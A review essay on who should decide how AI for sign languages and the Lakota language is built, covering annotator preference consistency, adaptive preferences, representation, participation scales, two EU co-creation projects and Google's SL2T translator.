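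Anna Stilz raises the problem that minorities such as the Navajo may have a voice but lack the votes to protect themselves, and that giving outsiders influence can undermine a group's ability to govern itself. This is especially serious for small communities. An AI sign language translator also affects doctors, employers, taxpayers and the hearing parents of deaf children, so if everyone affected had an equal vote, hearing people would control it.

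Supporters can respond by giving more influence to those with more at stake. *Equity, Social Justice and the All-Affected Principle* links the right to inclusion with essential interests in developing oneself and directing one's own life. A person's first language plainly affects both, while a doctor's interest in a quicker appointment does not. This version of the principle supports the third premise better than the simple one. Valentini's argument supports the premise separately, since signers created and maintain the language the system uses.

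### Why a representative sample is not enough

A company might accept all this and recruit a random sample of the public. It would then be relying on what Revel and Pénigaud call the "microcosm hypothesis", the assumption that a small, well-chosen group can represent the whole population within a margin of error.

Suppose a signing community makes up 0.3% of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people will contain three of its members on average, but about one sample in twenty (0.997^1,000 ≈ 5%) will contain none by chance, even if the company recruits fairly.

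Three people are also poor evidence about a whole community. If two of them prefer one translation, the share of all signers who prefer it could be well below half or close to 100%. Pollsters deal with this by recruiting more people from small groups. With 300 signers, the company could estimate the community's preferences quite well.

But to make the overall result represent the public again, it would have to reduce their weight to 0.3%, so recruiting more signers would improve the evidence without giving them any more power. In the medicine example, the misleading translation would win 79.8% of comparisons, compared with 80% with no signers, and the tuned program would still drop the "not".

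Discussion helps a little. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public hears arguments and talks in small groups before answering, so three signers among 1,000 participants might persuade others. But if the participants met in groups of ten, at least 97 of the 100 groups would have no signer.

Majority rule normally gives the losing side a reason to accept defeat. Coyne observes that this reason is stronger when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. Signers may be in the majority on taxes or transport, but they will always be outnumbered on questions about sign language.

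A fairer procedure has to depart from proportional representation. It could reserve decisions about signing for signers, require their agreement as well as the majority's, or protect certain rights from any vote. The all-affected principle can justify reserving these decisions for signers if hearing people have much less at stake. A sample of 1,000 signers would also give far better evidence than a sample of three, although they would still disagree with one another.

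### Are there preferences to find?

The argument so far has assumed that people have preferences before anyone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked months apart. He concluded that these people had no settled opinion and were answering because someone had asked. Later psychologists found that people often assemble a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

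Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour among AI annotators. In one dataset, PRISM, some people had rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team examined 44 cases in which a person's score varied by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as showing no real preference and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. The team selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts do not show how common the problem is.

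The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how consistent each person's ratings are. In it, 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. Across 281 comparisons, a person's scores for the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words.

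The team then tested whether this changes what a reward model would learn. They gave each annotator an inconsistency score. For each request, they repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote on whether the request was harmful. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

That figure is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11 requests. Together these make 28 requests, or about 19%, which is almost exactly the reported percentage.

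The inconsistency score is also questionable. It measures how much a person's ratings vary within a topic, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of requests. But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at many levels of harm, so an attentive person who rated a mild privacy request low and a serious one high could look inconsistent. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, perhaps partly because they treated everything on an alarming topic as harmful.

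Even an 11% change matters for a company that uses five annotators per item. It also means that a community's absence does more damage on some questions than on others. Signers have firm grounds for saying that a translation has dropped a "not". They may have no settled view on how cheerful an avatar at a railway station should be, and if so, including signers among the annotators would produce more answers but not much more information.

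Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of the items to check whether each annotator answers them the same way twice, and letting annotators say they cannot judge. Both would be useful in sign language projects. Excluding inconsistent annotators is riskier, because removing one signer from a sample of three would lose a third of the community's answers.

Preferences that people form only when asked are a problem for the perfect predictor too. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. Signers might give one answer alone at a screen and another after an evening's discussion at a Deaf club. The program could predict both, but someone would have to choose which to use and which options to offer. If the company makes those choices, it still has considerable control over the "correct" result.

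This weakens the claim that results are all that matter, at least where the procedure partly determines what counts as a good result. It is less of a problem for the authority model, because a jury's verdict is binding even though jurors usually have no opinion about the case before the trial.

### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

Some preferences are stable and sincere but still seem a poor guide to what would be good for the person. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has not tasted the grapes or thought carefully about what he wants. Without noticing, he has stopped wanting what he cannot have. Elster called this an adaptive preference and distinguished it from deliberately adjusting one's ambitions to one's circumstances, which can be sensible.

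In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. She described women in southern India who were badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water, but had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to compare their situation with others'. A government that measured only satisfaction would conclude that these women needed little. Nussbaum proposed judging societies by what people are actually able to do and be, including being healthy, taking part in social life and having some control over their surroundings.

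Two cases are especially difficult for AI developers. In the first, a Deaf woman went to a school that punished signing and taught her that sign language was broken English. She now prefers an avatar that signs in English word order because she thinks it looks more educated. In the second, a man has relied on poor interpreters all his life. He gives a stiff avatar four out of five because he can follow most of it, which is more than he expected.

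A perfect predictor would reproduce both preferences exactly. Another weakness of ordinary preference training is that if the man compares two stiff avatars, the data will show which he prefers but not that both are bad. The finished system could match his choices every time and still leave him struggling to understand his doctor.

The obvious remedy, discounting such answers, can become an excuse for paternalism. If a company may dismiss some preferences as the product of a bad upbringing, it can dismiss any it finds inconvenient. Deaf people know this reasoning well. The educators who voted against signing in 1880 were sure that speech was better for deaf children, whatever deaf adults thought. Someone who believed them could have explained a deaf adult's attachment to signing as the habit of someone never given the chance to speak.

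An outsider can also misread a reasonable compromise. A mother may speak the majority language to her children because it will help them find work, without believing that her own language is inferior. She might choose differently if schools and employers used her language.

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should give people options but not force anyone to use them. For the man with the stiff avatar, this means making a good interpreter available and letting him decide. If he still chooses the avatar, perhaps because he values privacy, there is much less reason to doubt his preference. This protects his freedom, but somebody still has to decide which options are important enough to guarantee, and Nussbaum's critics object that her list leaves that decision to philosophers.

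Serene Khader gives the people concerned a larger role. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably change given better conditions and some reflection. She also rejects the assumption that people with such preferences cannot think for themselves. An outsider who suspects that a preference is adaptive therefore has a reason to talk with the person, who may have good reasons that the outsider missed.

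In an annotation project, this would mean showing the man fluent human signing alongside the avatars, and testing what he understood as well as asking what he liked. The woman could watch Deaf signers use the grammar her school had condemned, discuss it with them and then choose again. If she still preferred English word order, the developers would have no good reason to overrule her, but they could let other users choose differently.

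Hearing people's preferences adapt as well. An engineer who has seen signing only in the corner of a television screen may think an interpreter's signing is how the language normally looks. A developer who questions Deaf annotators' preferences because they have adapted should be just as ready to question those of the hearing people who designed the system.

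## Who can speak for a language community

A developer who wants to "ask the Deaf community" still has to decide whom to contact. A national association, a Deaf researcher and an interpreter who grew up with Deaf parents may all give different advice. Someone can claim to speak for a group because its members chose them, because they know the group's situation, or because they are like its members.

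### Being chosen

National Deaf associations, some of which sit on an advisory committee at Google, can say that their members elected their officers. But signers who never joined had no vote, and members may have chosen those officers to campaign for interpreters and schools without thinking about AI.

Many spokespersons never stand for election. Townsend and Lupin point out that someone can gain the authority to speak for a group by taking on the role and meeting no objection. Silence is weak evidence of consent if group members don't know what the person is agreeing to. Townsend and Lupin also describe cases where outsiders treat someone as a spokesperson even though neither that person nor the group accepts it. A Deaf engineer who tests a colleague's avatar as a favour could be put in this position if the company announces that "the Deaf community" helped develop it.

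### Knowing the situation

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She was thinking mainly of academics, whose posts give them authority to describe other people's needs. She argued that privileged speakers can reinforce the inequality they want to reduce, because listeners come to rely on them instead of on the people concerned. But she rejected a general rule against speaking for others. If a hearing linguist notices that a hospital's signing avatar omits negation and says nothing because she is hearing, patients still have to rely on a faulty avatar.

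Alcoff asks people who want to speak for others to examine their reasons and how their own position affects what they say. She also asks them to remain answerable for their words and to consider their likely effects.

This advice is weak because it lets people judge for themselves whether they are qualified to speak for others. Many of the educators who voted against signing in 1880 had spent years with deaf children and were confident that speech would help them. Experts are better qualified to speak for a community when its members can contradict them.

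### Being alike

*Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, is the standard defence of descriptive representation, which means representation by people who share a group's typical experiences. Mansbridge accepts that sharing those experiences guarantees little by itself. In the early 1970s New Hampshire had a higher share of women in its legislature than any other US state, but most of those legislators did not see themselves as acting for women.

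Mansbridge argues that likeness helps most under four conditions:

- the group distrusts outsiders
- its interests are still unformed
- others have long doubted its members' ability to govern
- past discrimination has given it reason to doubt that the institution is legitimate

All four plausibly apply to sign language AI. The condition about unformed interests matters most in design, which raises questions nobody thought to put in a survey. For example, a Deaf team member may notice at once that a video window cuts off the signer's elbows.

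How many representatives a group needs depends on what they are there to do. Mansbridge gives the example of left-handed people, whose perspective matters when a committee discusses the design of surgical instruments. One left-hander could in theory supply that perspective, but in practice Mansbridge recommends several, because a lone member may hesitate to contradict everyone else and cannot hold all the group's opinions.

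The first of two serious objections is that voters may too easily trust a representative who resembles them. A Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that Black voters were so loyal that "You don't have any vigilance about your performance." A Deaf project leader might likewise escape criticism that a hearing one would face. Mansbridge expects the danger to shrink as more members of the group compete for such posts, since people can then compare them.

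The other objection is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share one nature. It tends to treat the concerns of the group's dominant members as everyone's, as happened when feminist organisations spoke of "sisterhood" but mostly meant white middle-class women. Mansbridge responds by justifying descriptive representation by a group's history. She asks whether the group has fewer representatives than chance would produce, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether a dominant group ever deliberately made that difficult. Deaf people have a strong case on all three counts. On this view, special measures are needed only while the barriers remain.

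She has since accepted an exception in *A Contingent "Yes" Revisited* (2023). She agrees that where a treaty gives an Indigenous people a right to representation, members of that people should represent it whether or not the four conditions hold.

### Fluency as a test of membership

Anyone who collects sign language data has to decide who counts as a signer. ASL Citizen looked for "fluent" signers in "trusted groups" that it did not name. Sem-Lex defined fluent signers as those who had acquired a sign language in childhood.

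A linguist who wants to study how early learners sign can reasonably select signers by the age at which they learned. But according to Desai and colleagues, early learners are not the largest group in Deaf communities, since most deaf children have hearing parents and many start signing late. A program trained only on early learners may work less well for people who learned later. Desai and colleagues object mainly that Sem-Lex presents its data as representative of deaf signers in general.

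These critics are all deaf or hard of hearing, but some began signing in their teens, so Sem-Lex's definition would probably exclude them. These late learners could still judge whether a translation had dropped a "not". They could also say whether they would accept an avatar in place of an interpreter, since early learners have no special authority on that question.

Ideas of fluency can also favour signers who are white and not disabled. Some people sign with one hand because they have a disability or are holding a shopping bag. Existing ASL dictionaries are biased towards white signers' vocabulary, so anyone who uses them to check fluency may mistake ordinary Black ASL for error. Mansbridge's three questions therefore apply within the Deaf community too, and a panel with no Black signers is poorly placed to speak for them. The same is true of the review's own team, which has two white and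 three Asian members.

### When the grounds conflict

Some deafblind people follow signing by placing their hands on the signer's. They cannot see the grammar conveyed by raised eyebrows, so the signer has to convey it by touch. A sighted Deaf adviser may know the language well and have faced exclusion by hearing people all their life, but still approve an on-screen avatar that people who rely on touch cannot use.

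Hearing children of Deaf parents often sign from infancy, and many interpret for their parents while still young. They can judge a signing avatar's grammar and may remember exactly what went wrong at their parents' medical appointments. But they can hear the doctor themselves, and if they become interpreters, their income may depend on how widely hospitals adopt AI. Their experience makes their testimony valuable, but it does not entitle them to accept a risk on Deaf patients' behalf.

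Deaf people who do not sign know what it is like to miss an announcement, but they cannot tell whether an avatar signs well, so their approval would be little evidence of its quality. They still have a stake in the technology. Many participants in the survey by Atwell and colleagues, especially hard-of-hearing ones, regretted not having learned to sign earlier, so a tool that gave schools an excuse to stop teaching signing could harm future signers. A deaf researcher in the survey also insisted that even deaf people who grew up with speech see things very differently from hearing people.

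Hearing parents of a deaf infant have legal authority over the child's care because a baby cannot decide and somebody must. They have it even though the child did not choose them and most of them have never signed. This authority covers only their own child and does not entitle them to speak for deaf people generally. Few hearing parents know what it is like to grow up deaf, but deaf adults can tell them. The child will also have opinions later, which is a reason to avoid choices that are hard to reverse, such as postponing sign language past the years when children learn languages most easily.

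Parents and Deaf adults are not always on opposite sides. One survey participant complained that Australia gives too little weight to parents of deaf children and to Deaf-led organisations.

### What an international survey found

Atwell and colleagues wanted to hear from deaf people beyond the United States and Europe. They published their questions in ten written languages, counting traditional and simplified Chinese separately, contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries, and posted in 39 Facebook groups. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they received 42 responses, nine of them from hearing people.

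The 42 respondents had lived on five continents. The researchers split each person's count among the countries where they had lived, which gave North America about 17 of the 42 and Africa six. The questions were in writing and recruitment was mostly online, so the survey probably missed many signers who read with difficulty or have poor internet access, some of whom may need signed technology most.

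The researchers asked whether anyone should develop sign language technology at all.

| Respondents | Yes | No | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf (21) | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Hard of hearing (12) | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing (9) | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Only one person was completely opposed, but a third of the deaf and hard-of-hearing people did not give an unqualified yes. One would agree "if Deaf researchers are involved at each step". Another expected the technology to arrive anyway and thought the only open question was who would lead.

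More than 80% of deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents hoped that the technology would make services more widely available, but they agreed less about the risks. Poor performance worried 52% of deaf respondents but only 25% of hard-of-hearing respondents, some of whom said captions already met many of their needs. Among deaf respondents, 81% were concerned about hearing people making money from the technology, compared with 33% of hearing respondents.

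Participants differed sharply. One said automatic captioning had changed their life, and another accused interpreters of exploiting deaf people by charging high fees. A third did not want to rely on a machine for anything as important as interpretation. A fourth feared that hearing people would make less effort because they would wrongly think "there's an app for that".

Atwell and colleagues suggest that people who see deafness as a cultural identity are more sceptical of the technology, but their figures are mixed. Of the 13 respondents who saw deafness only as an identity, 10 favoured development, compared with 16 of the 26 who saw it as both an identity and a disability. Only two respondents saw it purely as a disability.

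The groups are so small that a few more replies could change the pattern. The researchers also don't break opinions down by continent, so readers can't tell from the results whether Deaf people in Kenya, for example, want something different from Deaf people in Canada.

### Which Deaf leaders?

Deaf leadership would meet the condition several respondents set, but someone still has to choose the leaders. Desai and colleagues, who call for such leadership, warn that attention may go to "those who already have the most power", hiding inequalities among Deaf people. They apply this warning to themselves, acknowledging that their literacy and education may not be typical of Deaf communities. All five attended mainstream schools for most or all of their education.

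Mansbridge notes that few legislators now come from working-class backgrounds, which makes it harder for working-class voters to trust them. AI research selects even more strongly for education than legislatures do, because leading a laboratory normally requires a technical degree and good written English. A signer who left school at 14 is unlikely to lead one, but could sit on the panel that decides what the laboratory builds.

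Desai and colleagues do not say how to choose among Deaf researchers, and they admit they do not fully know. They argue that people with more at stake should at least make the difficult decisions. This is a good reason to prefer Deaf leaders to hearing ones, but it also means that an educated Deaf leader should sometimes defer to other Deaf people who have more at stake.

### The Lakota Language Consortium

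A people with its own government may still be hard to consult. Lakota, an Indigenous language of the northern plains of the United States, has about 2,000 speakers, most of them elders. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (Wright, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that linguists and community members have written it in more than ten spelling systems over more than a century.

The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit, publishes dictionaries, textbooks and apps, and created a spelling system it called the Standard Lakota Orthography. Linguists wanted a new system because the older ones, devised by missionaries, left out many of the language's sounds. But in a report by The World (2016), a Lakota speaker named Marie preferred the missionary spelling and thought the extra letters were there to help learners.

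Wright and colleagues report that many Lakota people object to any single standard for such a varied language. One spelling standard is also contentious because an outside body created it and sought copyright over cultural materials. The Standing Rock reservation, which straddles North and South Dakota, adopted it because it was easier to teach, but calls it the "suggested" spelling.

Developers may not need to wait for a community to settle on one spelling before building AI for its language. Wright and colleagues trained a model to read scanned pages in two older spellings. With the simpler of their two methods, a single model misread 5.4% of characters in Lakota text in one spelling and 3.5% in the other. It was about as accurate as a separate model for each spelling, though the test used only 44 pages.

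The copyright dispute began with the family of Delores Taken Alive, a Standing Rock elder who had helped develop the consortium's dictionary, according to Schafer (2024) in the Native news outlet ICT. After she died in 2020, her grandson Ray, a Lakota teacher, asked for recordings of her. He says that Jan Ullrich, the consortium's linguistic director, who is not Native, told him he could not share them without a grant. Ray Taken Alive began posting his own lessons online and then received a copyright infringement notice. Nobody can copyright a language, but the consortium owned the copyright in its teaching materials.

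In May 2022 Standing Rock's tribal council banned the consortium from its land. The next year the consortium filed an ethics complaint against Ray Taken Alive and his wife with South Dakota's education board. Nine tribes wrote in support of the couple, and the board let them keep their teaching licences. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, which had previously supported the consortium, did not write. The consortium works with three schools on the tribe's Pine Ridge reservation.

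Standing Rock has since sued in its own court. It relies on a 2015 tribal code in which the tribe claims ownership of cultural resources found on tribal land. The code's definition of these resources can include the language and oral history. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the consortium replies that the speakers signed releases in return for payment. It argues that, under the tribe's reading, members would need the council's permission to sell a traditional story or dub a film into Lakota. It also says it sent the tribe the recordings of these speakers in 2022, with a free and permanent licence to use them.

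Several people and groups here can claim to speak, but each claim has limits. Delores Taken Alive could agree to the use of her own voice, but not on behalf of every Lakota speaker. The council can speak for Standing Rock's citizens, but Lakota speakers at Pine Ridge belong to a different tribe with its own government. The consortium can point out that Ullrich was the only non-Native member of its board when Schafer wrote, but the tribes did not elect that board. *Speaking Authorship*, a law review article, argues that the consortium has nonetheless gained significant influence over Lakota, even beyond Standing Rock, with the help of millions of dollars in federal grants.

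In a statement in Marlena Myles' *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language*, Ray Taken Alive proposes that elders lead, with learners beside them and allies "riding humbly in the backseat". This order gives the most weight to those who know the language best, but experienced speakers disagree with one another. Taken Alive's grandmother worked with the consortium's linguists for years, while Marie was unconvinced by their alphabet.

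### Does disagreement make collective preferences meaningless?

A sceptic could conclude that a divided community has no collective preference for anyone to respect. There is a mathematical version of this worry, which goes back to Condorcet. Suppose Lakota readers fall into three equal groups that rank a missionary spelling, a standard spelling and a local one as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
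|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missionary | Standard | Local |
| 2 | Standard | Local | Missionary |
| 3 | Local | Missionary | Standard |

Suppose two thirds of a language's readers prefer the missionary spelling to the standard one, two thirds prefer the standard to the local, and two thirds prefer the local to the missionary. Each spelling loses to one of the others, so if the readers vote on two spellings and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. A company that ran such a vote and announced "the community's preference" might be reporting a result determined by the order it chose.

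Parliaments and town councils can face the same problem, yet few people think their decisions mean nothing. Members agree on rules before they vote, and they accept the result because they accept the rules. Such a vote gives a community a decision even when its members share no preference. Developers also disagree among themselves and still choose. If disagreement disqualified a community from deciding, the choice would pass to a company that may be just as divided and has less at stake.

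The comparison with public bodies is imperfect. A parliament normally has an electoral roll, and Standing Rock can say who its citizens are, but signers have no such list. They may disagree about whether hearing children of Deaf parents or deaf people who do not sign should have a vote, and they cannot settle that by voting without first deciding who may take part. A developer can partly avoid the problem by consulting different people on different questions, such as deafblind signers on touch and patients on hospital interpreting. But the developer is then choosing who gets a say, and should let people who were left out challenge that choice.

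Many disagreements can be handled by offering more than one option. A Lakota keyboard can include several spellings, and an avatar can include regional signs. A shared decision is harder to avoid when one choice rules out the others, such as when a hospital stops booking interpreters or a project releases recordings that nobody can take back. In those cases a bare majority isn't a good enough reason to go ahead, because the people who voted against will also have to live with the result.

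## Taking part in sign language AI, from consultation to leadership

A developer that has found suitable people to consult still has to decide how much power to give them. Companies and universities use the word "co-creation" for anything from a single focus group to a jointly run laboratory. Asking who could stop the project helps show how much power participants have.

| Form of participation | What Deaf people do | Who can stop the project |
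|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions, which the developer may ignore | The developer |
| User testing | Try a version and report its faults | The developer |
| Co-creation | Share in decisions from the choice of problem onwards | Either side, if the agreement requires both to consent |
| Leadership | Direct the work | The Deaf leader, but also the employer and the funder |
| Binding control | Approve or refuse, through a body that answers to signers | That body |

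Deaf people can decline to take part in any of these, but their refusal stops a project only if the developer cannot go ahead without them.

The best-known scale of this kind comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a 1969 city planning paper by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban renewal. The ladder's eight rungs are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein thought the first two were not participation and called the next three tokenism. Placation means giving a few residents seats on a committee while officials keep the right to decide, and most advisory committees belong on this rung. "Tokenism" may be too harsh for a committee whose advice officials usually follow, but its members can do little if the officials stop listening.

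Lepp and colleagues adapted their ratings of sign language projects from a scale that is also based on who makes the decisions. At level 1 of the original scale, researchers ask for people's opinions without feeling obliged to act on them. At level 2, they take the contributions seriously but still make the final decision. The two sides share most decisions only above level 2. In a mixed team of equals, hearing members can block a decision as easily as deaf members can. Arnstein's top rung gives residents more power than that, because they can overrule the officials.

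Lepp and colleagues also borrow a definition of co-creation from business research that requires only a continuing dialogue between users and developers. A company could meet that definition and still make every decision itself, though Lepp and colleagues' own ratings are stricter.

A single rating for a whole project can hide differences within it, so Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto (2025), in *User Involvement in the Research and Development Life Cycle*, looked at users' roles in each phase, again across 111 articles. The original scale likewise separates how much control people have, how varied they are and which stages they take part in. A project with one Deaf director and no other signers would score high on control and low on variety.

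### The duty to consult

Governments, unlike most companies, have a legal duty to consult disabled people. Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, in decisions that concern them. In General Comment No. 7, issued in 2018, the UN committee that monitors the convention said that consultation should start early and that authorities should explain afterwards how they considered people's views. The committee also distinguished organisations run by disabled people from those that others run for them.

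The article does not give anyone a veto. A health ministry would probably comply if it consulted the national Deaf association, took its objections seriously, and explained why it was buying a signing avatar anyway. The article also does not bind companies directly, and the United States, where Google is based, has signed the convention but not ratified it.

The duty matters more when public money pays for the technology. The European Union is a party to the convention, and in 2018 its research programme invited bids to develop mobile apps that translate between signed and spoken languages. It required bidders to work with end users throughout. But the programme had already decided to fund apps, so deaf people could help shape them but had no say over whether the money should go to something else.

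### Two European projects

The European Union of the Deaf, which represents national Deaf associations, took part in 13 bids for that money. Two won grants, EASIER (€4 million) and SignON (€5.6 million). *Lessons in co-creation* (De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen, 2024) describes what happened. Van Landuyt and Omardeen worked on both projects for the European Union of the Deaf.

The organisation joined because it expected the projects to go ahead with or without it. It had some bargaining power because the funder wanted evidence of user involvement. It turned down bids that offered it a token role, and several that proposed AI translation in settings where deaf organisations had opposed it, such as broadcasting. It led the work on user involvement in both successful projects. Its influence was probably greatest before the grants came through, when the other partners still needed its name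 on the application.

Deaf people changed what SignON was meant to be used for. The original plan included workplace conversations and emergency news, but users rejected some of these uses, and the team narrowed its plans to low-risk situations, mainly in hotels and restaurants. Deaf people had much less influence on the technology itself. SignON held many community events but had not planned to show users the system during development, so people mostly discussed it in the abstract. EASIER's schedule included two rounds of evaluation, in which paid participants saw unfinished versions.

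Neither SignON nor EASIER had a deaf academic as principal investigator. Deaf people held four of the six seats on SignON's advisory board and two of the four on EASIER's, all unpaid.

Deaf staff also did a lot of unplanned work, which took time from the jobs they had been hired to do. They booked interpreters for meetings when colleagues forgot, and taught hearing communications staff how to make videos for deaf viewers. When SignON's Spanish partners turned out to have no contacts among signers in Spain, Van Landuyt used his own to organise an event in Madrid. Some hearing colleagues also pressed deaf staff to supply data. In interpreted conversations, deaf staff often had to adjust their signing so that the interpreter could follow.

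De Meulder and colleagues conclude that co-creation without more deaf researchers risks "merely paying lip service to deaf communities". Developers usually bring deaf people in as users, after others have set the research questions. The few who know enough about AI to challenge those questions get too many requests to take part, which leaves them less time to become researchers or lead their own projects. More focus groups would add to these requests without changing who sets the questions. De Meulder and colleagues therefore want projects to train deaf people in machine learning, linguistics and design, and to make an increase in deaf researchers a required result.

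This account relies on informal observations that the two staff members had not planned to collect, and on later conversations with De Meulder. The technical partners might remember some of it differently. But the make-up of the boards and the lack of a deaf principal investigator are matters of record, and they support the main argument.

Training takes years, however, and a Deaf principal investigator still answers to a university and a funder. De Meulder and colleagues make a good case that Deaf leaders would ask different questions and waste less of their Deaf colleagues' time. Whether those leaders would also answer to other signers depends on how a project chooses them and who can remove them.

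### What the two sides know about each other

For *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 machine-learning practitioners and 10 ASL signers to examine why collaboration on sign language AI is difficult. Of the practitioners, 60% wrongly believed that most deaf people who sign are bilingual. A developer who believes this may assume that any signer can check an English translation or manage with captions. About half thought "hearing impaired" was an acceptable term, though Deaf communities reject it. Some practitioners who had already worked on sign language processing shared these misconceptions, and many of those with such experience could not sign at all.

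Practitioners were drawn mainly by available datasets and technical progress, while signers cared more about social impact, the involvement of Deaf advocates and whether the practitioners could sign. Nine of the ten signers prioritized real-time translation from signing into speech. The most popular topic among practitioners was sign language understanding, which 57% of them chose, but only one signer did.

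That result complicates some Deaf scholars' complaint that the field puts too much effort into translation. Ten people cannot represent all ASL users, and they may have wanted translation while disliking the way researchers pursue it. Still, Deaf researchers can also misjudge other signers' priorities, so a Deaf-led project needs to ask them what they want.

In the second part of the study, eight pairs, each with one ASL expert and one machine-learning expert, planned an imaginary project by writing questions about it without trying to answer them. They produced 150 questions. On data collection, the ASL experts asked "Who should we recruit?" and the machine-learning experts asked "What are our resources?" The ASL experts also wanted to know why the project should exist and whom it might harm. One feared that AI would reduce the variety of sign languages, and warned that this "could be a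 form of genocide."

Signers said communication was the biggest obstacle to working with hearing people. Interpreters were scarce and varied in quality, and written messages lost nuance. A project that doesn't budget for good interpreters will struggle to share decisions with them.

This study shows that pairing the two kinds of expert brings up questions that engineers might miss. Nobody built a system in the study, so it doesn't show whether the answers would lead to a better translator.

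### How Google's SL2T works

In August 2026 Google released SL2T ("sign-language-to-text") on its Pixel 11 phones. The user signs to the front camera, with one or two hands, and the phone types a translation. SL2T works in Gboard, Google's keyboard, and in Live Transcribe, an app that captions speech. So far it translates only from ASL into English.

The phone tracks points on the signer's body, sends only their coordinates to Google's servers, and discards the video. On the servers, the model turns the moving points into English text, without glosses, while the person is still signing. About a quarter of its training data was ASL, and the rest came from dozens of other sign languages. Google DeepMind reports that training on more than 50 languages together worked better than training on one at a time.

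SL2T scored 70 on FLEURS-ASL, a benchmark for translating ASL into English, which is higher than any earlier system's score. The scores come from BLEURT, a trained program that rates how close a translation is to a reference text. A human baseline for translating single sentences on the same benchmark scored 64.6. This does not mean that SL2T translates better than people do, because the reference is the English sentence from which the signing was made, and a good translator may word it differently.

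The recordings were also made with unusual care, by five certified Deaf interpreters who prepared for an estimated five to six hours for each hour of material. Someone signing with one hand at a bus stop will be harder to follow. Google worked on one-handed signing, on left-handed signers and on stopping the model from producing text when nobody is signing, but the benchmark score does not measure how well this work succeeded.

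Google has published some of SL2T's mistakes. In a sentence about a bird of prey, the model misread the rapid fingerspelling of "prey" and wrote that the creature "eats grey". It also left out the claws. Google says the model still makes errors with rare signs, passive constructions, signs that depict an object's shape or movement, and tense when the context does not make it clear. A wrong tense seldom matters in a message to a friend, but in a clinic it could suggest that a patient still takes a medicine she has stopped taking.

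Google presents using body points as a way to protect privacy. The points hide the user's face and surroundings, but they may still reveal who is signing. Moryossef, Sant and Jiang (2025), in *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer*, trained a program to recognise people from such points in a collection of single signs. It picked the right signer 80% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Giving each signer other people's body proportions cut this to 52%, but a program trained and tested on the altered points recognised only 57% of the signs, instead of 81%. The program that identified signers had to choose among people it had already seen, which is easier than identifying a stranger.

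### Which decisions Google shared

Google DeepMind says that Deaf perspectives "shaped every stage" of SL2T.

| Decision | Deaf people's part, as Google describes it |
|---|---|
| What to build | Sam Sepah, a Deaf employee, conceived the project |
| What data to use | Deaf partners took part in collecting it |
| How to design the model | No specific role |
| Whether it works | Deaf users took part in studies |
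| What to work on next | An advisory committee influences priorities |
| What effects it may have | Deaf experts helped to assess them, and Google co-wrote a report |
| When and where to release it | No specific role |

The project did well on the first decision, which hearing researchers usually make. Google's acknowledgements list Sepah among those who gave additional support, outside the core teams that developed the model and put it on phones. Google does not say whether anyone on those teams is deaf.

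The AI Sign Language Advisory Committee brings together Deaf organisations from several countries and individual experts. Google calls this "participatory governance" and says that the communities most affected "directly influence our development priorities". Influence is less than a right to decide, and Google does not say that the committee can delay or refuse a release. The committee, as Google describes it, belongs on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder. It would be at about level 2 on the scale that Lepp and colleagues use, a level that only two of their 111 papers reached. SL2T can therefore involve Deaf people more than nearly all earlier research did while Google still makes the final decisions.

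The impact report, which describes the system's abilities and limits, comes closest to a shared decision. A co-author can normally refuse to sign a report that plays down a product's faults. A refusal would embarrass the company, but the company could still release the product. Google plans to write such reports jointly for all its major sign language releases, so the committee should have this leverage again.

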